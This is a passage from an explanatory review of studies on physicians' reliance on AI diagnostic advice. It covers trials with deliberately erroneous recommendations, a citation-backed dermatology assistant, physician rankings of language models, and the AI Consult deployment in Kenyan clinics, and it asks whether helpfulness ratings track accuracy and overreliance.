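Dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted more of its corrections but also more of its mistakes, as participants did in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment. The paper reports that trust explained 24% of the variation in relative AI reliance (RAIR) and 21% in relative self-reliance (RSR). However, its test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%, so a dermatologist's trust in the AI would be a poor guide to how well they used it.

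### Training in AI

Hospitals can teach doctors how AI goes wrong, even though they can't give every doctor a specialist's knowledge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint of a randomised trial, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

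The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases in a study that ran between June and August 2025. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual references. Half of the physicians received the model's ordinary recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps.

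| | Ordinary recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases where both groups received ordinary advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the harm in the other three was about twice what the table shows.

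Overreliance may not explain the whole difference in scores. The comparison group had good advice on every case, so the other group may have scored lower partly because it had less useful help. The trial had no group without AI to separate the two effects. It also had no untrained physicians, so it is unknown how many mistakes the course prevented, if any.

The results show that physicians could still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training, even when using the AI was optional. A physician who knows that language models make mistakes still has to work out which of her six recommendations are wrong, which mostly requires knowledge of the diseases.

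## Whether helpfulness ratings track diagnostic accuracy

Physicians who can't reliably identify wrong recommendations might still collectively give ratings that a hospital can use. The hospital could have 50 doctors rate two tools and buy the one they prefer, or it could collect a rating for every suggestion and check the low-rated ones for mistakes. The first plan assumes that the more accurate tool gets higher ratings, and the second assumes that wrong suggestions get lower ratings than correct ones.

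### Tools, users and cases

A hospital can ask whether better-rated tools give more accurate diagnoses, whether doctors who rate a tool higher diagnose better with it, and whether higher-rated advice is more often right. Any one of these could be true without the others.

Suppose tool A is right on 90% of cases and tool B on 70%, and doctors rate A 4.4 out of 5 on average and B 3.4. The more accurate tool gets the higher rating. But if each doctor gives A the same score for every case, the ratings don't show which 10% of its suggestions are wrong.

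Suppose a beginner and a specialist both use tool A. The beginner's accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, and she rates the tool 5. The specialist's accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, and she rates it 3. Both ratings are fair because the tool helped the beginner far more, but the beginner still makes more wrong diagnoses. A hospital that compared ratings with final accuracy would conclude that higher ratings go with lower accuracy, while one that compared them with each doctor's improvement would conclude that higher ratings go with larger gains.

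Ratings can also track accuracy from case to case but be a poor guide to which of two tools is more accurate. Doctors might mark down bad advice from both tools but give one an extra point in every case because they like its writing style. Something similar happened in Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray study, where text explanations raised ratings overall without weakening the link between ratings and accuracy in individual cases.

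Helpfulness ratings would help a hospital find particular mistakes only if they tracked accuracy from case to case. To test whether they do, researchers need a judgement of each piece of advice.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, collected such judgements from 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Their assistant, CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a textbook and gives an answer with the passages it used. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic could install on its own computers.

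Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. On each question, physicians first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers asked physicians to judge the support separately from whether they believed the answer. They also highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so that a famous source wouldn't sway the physicians.

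The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Based on the study's counts, CORA alone would have scored about 87.5%.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA's answer was right | 92.9% | 65.8% |
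| Physician's final answer was right | 87.7% | 65.5% |
| Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right first answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The top row shows that the physicians' judgements tracked accuracy between cases. For each of its 192 questions, three physicians judged whether CORA's answer had support, and the majority view counted. The percentages imply that CORA got 24 questions wrong and that the majority saw no support for its answer in 13 of them. A physician who double-checked only the 38 answers without apparent support would therefore have found just over half of CORA's mistakes.

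The other 11 mistakes seemed to have a citation supporting them, and such mistakes may lead physicians to abandon correct answers (bottom row). Physicians who had started with the right answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but nearly always kept it when no citation seemed to.

Physicians had good reason to be swayed by apparent support. When only one of the two was right, the physician or CORA, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases with apparent support and 50 of 75 without it. Physicians would have scored higher by accepting every CORA answer, since they missed 61 useful corrections and lost 17 right answers to its mistakes. But a clinic that keeps a physician in charge to catch the AI's errors depends on decisions like the 48 in the bottom row, where the physician was right and CORA was wrong.

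### Twenty-three lost answers, or seventeen

The physicians gave up 23 right answers in total, but the bottom row includes only 17 (15 with apparent support and 2 without). Chanda and colleagues don't explain the gap. By their counts, the other six, which RSR leaves out, must come from questions where the physician and CORA were both right at first and the physician then switched to a wrong answer.

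A passage might have confused the physician, or she might have had second thoughts. The Swedish students and doctors who judged photographs of eardrums also gave up some correct diagnoses that the AI agreed with. With CORA, this happened in 6 of 473 cases (1.3%). At that rate, such changes of mind would explain less than one of the 17 correct answers given up when CORA was wrong.

### What the citation study leaves open

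The RSR figures come from 48 decisions. Their 95% intervals run from 17.2% to 52.6% with apparent support and from 79.2% to 100% without it. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be much smaller than 57 points.

It's harder to tell what caused the difference, because the researchers didn't assign support at random. Physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those who were already starting to accept that answer may have judged the passages more generously, so the apparent support may have resulted partly from their change of mind. CORA may also have found its most plausible passages for questions where the physicians' first answers were partly guesses.

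Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could have supported a wrong answer, so any apparent support must have been an illusion. This assumes the official answer to every exam question was correct and up to date. A recent guideline could support an answer that an older exam marks as wrong.

Nobody rated helpfulness, which is also different from apparent support. A passage can support an answer without helping a physician who already knew what it says. A passage about the wrong disease could be very helpful if it alerts her to a bad answer, even though it doesn't support that answer. Similarly, Kayser and colleagues' participants gave credit to heatmaps that made no sense.

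Still, ratings of usefulness show a similar pattern. In *Do as AI say*, where usefulness was part of the score, radiologists rated wrong advice about one point lower than correct advice on a 7-point scale, yet they accepted about half of it. Doctors can give high ratings to the wrong advice they believe, even when wrong advice is rated lower on average.

### Physicians' rankings and a benchmark

*Do I Trust the AI?* offers the most direct comparison between whole tools. Six language models and eight physicians worked through nine invented cases by questioning a simulated patient, then gave a diagnosis and outlined treatment. Another 37 physicians scored and ranked the results. The researchers used the weights described earlier to combine the scores into one measure of how capable each model seemed, and compared it with the model's accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark built from real clinical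 cases.

Models that did better on the benchmark generally seemed more capable to the physicians. The physicians placed Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 at the top and DeepSeek-V3 last among the models, although DeepSeek-V3 still ranked above physicians working outside their own specialty. (All six models were well behind the best available by late 2026.)

Among the more accurate models, a gain in accuracy apparently raised perceived capability less than it did among the less accurate ones. If that pattern is real, ratings would be useful for identifying a poor tool but less useful for choosing between two strong ones, which is the choice a hospital is more likely to face. The evidence for the exact shape of the relationship is thin. The researchers fitted a flexible curve that accounted for 97% of the variation, but such a curve can fit six points closely whatever their pattern.

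The study also made it easier to rate accurately by giving the physicians two kinds of help that doctors don't have at work. They had reference answers beside each case, so they could see which diagnoses were wrong, and the researchers had rewritten everything in a common style, so fluent writing was less of an advantage. The physicians also didn't use the models' advice to make their own decisions, so the study can't show whether a higher-ranked model would have improved their diagnoses.

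Even with the answers in front of them, physicians ranked the models partly on qualities other than diagnostic accuracy. To identify these qualities, the researchers shuffled the scores for one quality at a time and checked whether the physicians' ranking moved close to the benchmark's. This happened in 8,065 of 10,000 tries for clinical acceptability and 7,143 for the logic of the questions, but in only 147 for diagnostic accuracy. The two rankings seem to have differed mainly because of how physicians judged whether an answer looked workable and whether the questions made sense.

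The six models differed greatly in knowledge, but the link between ratings and accuracy looks weaker when tools differ mainly in presentation. Doctors preferred X-ray explanations that left their overall accuracy unchanged, and people in the food experiment gave slightly better ratings to designs that misled them more. The physicians in Haifa thought the AI made reports better, but blinded specialists saw no improvement.

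### AI Consult in Kenya

None of these comparisons followed patients. The best evidence from real clinics comes from Penda Health in Kenya, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. One officer, Njeri, heard a whoosh in a baby's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a problem and started treatment. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she told Michigan Public (2026), crediting the software that checks her work.

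That software, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o as she types. It shows a green tick if the model finds nothing wrong, a yellow bell if it has moderate concerns, and a red alert that she must read before continuing.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the introduction of an AI decision support tool at 15 of Penda's clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. Physicians from several countries then reviewed a sample of visits without knowing who had used AI, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had the tool (95% interval 6.9% to 24.2%). The error rates were about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it.

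Clinicians' ratings were even more favourable. All the clinicians with AI Consult who answered the survey said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. Only 36 of the 57 clinicians answered, but a majority would still have been positive even if the other 21 had all disagreed.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult in which 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients.

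| | Introduction at 15 clinics | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' ratings | All 36 who answered said care improved | None among the results |
| Diagnosis | 16% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Patients, with AI and without | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better after 8 days | Treatment failed in 2.2% and 2.0% within 14 days |

The ratings therefore agreed with the reviews of diagnosis, but neither study established a benefit for patients. In the trial, treatment failed slightly more often with AI before adjustment for clinician and clinic, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with a worthwhile benefit or with none. Failures were so rare that even a very good tool could have prevented only a small number.

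Part of the improvement in diagnosis may also reflect better record-keeping, because the reviewers in both studies worked from the clinicians' notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. In the trial, for example, clinicians with AI were no more likely than those without it to diagnose high blood pressure (4.7% of adults against 5.5%, a difference that could be due to chance).

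### Well-liked advice that clinicians ignored

The Kenyan ratings can't show whether the clinicians who liked AI Consult most also diagnosed best with it, because the survey was anonymous and nobody could match clinicians' ratings to their errors. Each clinician also rated the tool only as a whole, as the doctors in Madrid did.

Clinicians rated the support favourably but didn't always follow it. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 716 cases. Since most of the advice was good, underreliance was probably more common than overreliance.

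Penda had the same problem in its earlier study. During the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left almost as many red ones unresolved as clinicians whose alerts were hidden, and the 6.4% reduction in diagnostic errors could have been chance. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach the others, and told each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% where the alerts stayed hidden.

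The survey came after this campaign, in which clinical leaders presented real cases where a red alert had improved a patient's care. Hearing about these cases may have made clinicians better at using the tool, and may also have raised its ratings directly. Korom and colleagues had another reason to hope for good ratings, because several of them worked for Penda or OpenAI, which funded the study.

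Two reviews of an earlier version of AI Consult show that ratings can depend heavily on who gives them. Penda's own quality team rated 99 pieces of its advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding) and scored none below 3. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. If that were the true rate, the chance of finding no harmful advice in a sample of 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, and the two groups probably had different ideas of what counts as harmful.

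### What accuracy and reliance leave out

So far, accuracy has been the standard for judging ratings. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers depend too much on that standard. They say evaluations built around trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task can miss both how an AI fails clinicians and how it helps them.

Most experiments treat a clinician's response as a choice between accepting and rejecting the AI's diagnosis. In practice, she might take one idea from a suggestion and ignore the rest, or use the AI's explanation to show a patient why he needs an operation or to justify a decision to a colleague. In all of these cases, she would be just as accurate without the AI, but she would have good reason to call it helpful.

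Their most serious challenge is to the experiments on wrong advice. In an experiment, the case ends once the AI has misled the clinician into a mistake. In a hospital, the same wrong suggestion might lead her to order a test or see the patient again soon, and she might then find the right diagnosis. RSR would count the correct diagnosis she gave up but not her later recovery of it.

This seems right for false alarms. If the AI wrongly flags a cancer, a biopsy will probably correct the mistake, though with some burden on the patient. It's less convincing when the AI misses a cancer, because a clinician who trusts the result has no reason to order the biopsy.

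Sivaraman and colleagues prefer studies in which clinicians do realistic work with the AI, such as writing a radiology report in their own words, and researchers measure whether it helps them reach their actual goals. They don't defend rating scales as such, but they would keep measures of trust and reliance where these suit the tool.

Their argument does support asking clinicians for their opinions, provided the questions are specific. Clinicians at Penda told the developers when AI Consult's advice required patient history they didn't routinely collect, or tests their clinics couldn't do. Someone checking that advice against a textbook might have called it correct. The developers changed the model's instructions in response to the clinicians' feedback, which they could hardly have done from an average helpfulness score of 3.8.

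### Does a high opinion cause overreliance?

Even if perceived helpfulness and overreliance rise together, one may not cause the other. A doctor might follow wrong advice because she thinks highly of the tool. She might also rate the advice highly because she has already followed it and wants to feel she decided well. Or she might know little about the disease, which would make the advice more welcome and its errors harder to spot.

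In most of these studies, doctors rated the AI's helpfulness after making their decision, so the rating can't have caused the decision. At best, it is a proxy for an opinion they held before deciding.

A better test is to change doctors' opinion of the advice while keeping the advice the same. *Do as AI say* did this by labelling some of the advice as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had that label but apparently followed it just as often. This suggests that a higher opinion of advice may not make doctors more likely to follow it when it is wrong. But the label lowered ratings only slightly, and each doctor saw few wrong suggestions, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

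Overreliance can also change while perceived helpfulness stays the same. This happened when radiologists in a study by Spitzer and colleagues received lists of diagnoses, so perceived helpfulness can't explain the difference in their overreliance.

Other evidence suggests that helpfulness ratings may not track accuracy. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which people said they trusted a language model's answers more when these came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. Random citations can't make an answer better, so the appearance of evidence must have raised people's trust. However, the participants weren't experts, and the trust they reported may not match how they would have used the answers.

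Researchers could also use a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a design into the part that passes through people's opinions and the rest. In its simplest form:

**Effect through helpfulness = rise in the rating due to the design × extra wrong advice accepted per rating point**

Suppose explanations make doctors accept 6 percentage points more wrong advice and raise helpfulness ratings by half a point. Suppose also that, among doctors who saw the same design, those who rated it one point higher accepted 4 percentage points more wrong advice. The effect through helpfulness would be 0.5 × 4, or 2 of the 6 percentage points.

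The 4 is the least reliable number in this calculation because the researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not who liked them. If doctors who knew less about the disease both liked the explanations more and accepted more wrong advice, the 4 would reflect their lack of knowledge, and the true effect through helpfulness could be zero.

A more convincing experiment would raise doctors' opinion of a tool for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. All the doctors would see the same cases and advice, but half would first hear colleagues praise the tool or use a faster version of it. The researchers would ask both groups to rate the tool before any wrong advice appeared, then compare the groups' RSR. Telling half the doctors that the tool was 95% accurate wouldn't work as well, because it's reasonable to follow a more accurate tool more often.

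Liking a tool could also increase harm without making doctors less careful, because doctors use a tool more often when they like it, as Davis found with office software. In the citation study, physicians lost about 23 right answers per 1,000 questions to wrong advice. A doctor who consulted such a tool four times as often would lose four times as many right answers, even if her RSR stayed the same. She would still gain far more than she lost, because the advice also corrected about 149 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. Short experiments in which everyone sees the same number of cases can miss the additional errors that come from more frequent use.

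### What to report beside a helpfulness score

Chanda and colleagues recommend that evaluations report separately on the cases where the clinician and the AI disagree, and especially on those where the AI is wrong. Their own study shows how little space this takes:

| What to report | Result in the citation study |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of clinicians alone | 521 of 736 (70.8%) |
| Accuracy of the AI alone, on the same cases | 644 of 736 (87.5%) |
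| Accuracy of clinicians with the AI | 608 of 736 (82.6%) |
| Useful corrections accepted (RAIR) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Correct answers kept against wrong advice (RSR) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |
| Average helpfulness when the AI was right | Not collected |
| Average helpfulness when the AI was wrong | Not collected |

The counts matter as much as the percentages, particularly for RSR.

The last two rows would show whether ratings can help find mistakes. If a tool's average rating is 4.3 when it is right and 4.2 when it is wrong, a hospital shouldn't rely on low ratings to find the errors. Researchers would need to ask for a rating after each case or, if that is too much work, after a random sample of cases. They should also report how many clinicians they invited to answer and how many did, and ask separately about speed, reassurance and new ideas.

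An evaluation should also describe how serious the mistakes were, which none of these figures show.

Hospitals can collect some of this during ordinary care, without asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis first. At Penda, AI Consult also ran for clinicians who didn't have access to it and recorded the alerts they would have seen. Reviewers could identify the wrong alerts and count how often clinicians did what those alerts recommended, with and without seeing them. As with the hidden suggestions in Madrid, the difference would estimate overreliance, but this time with real patients.
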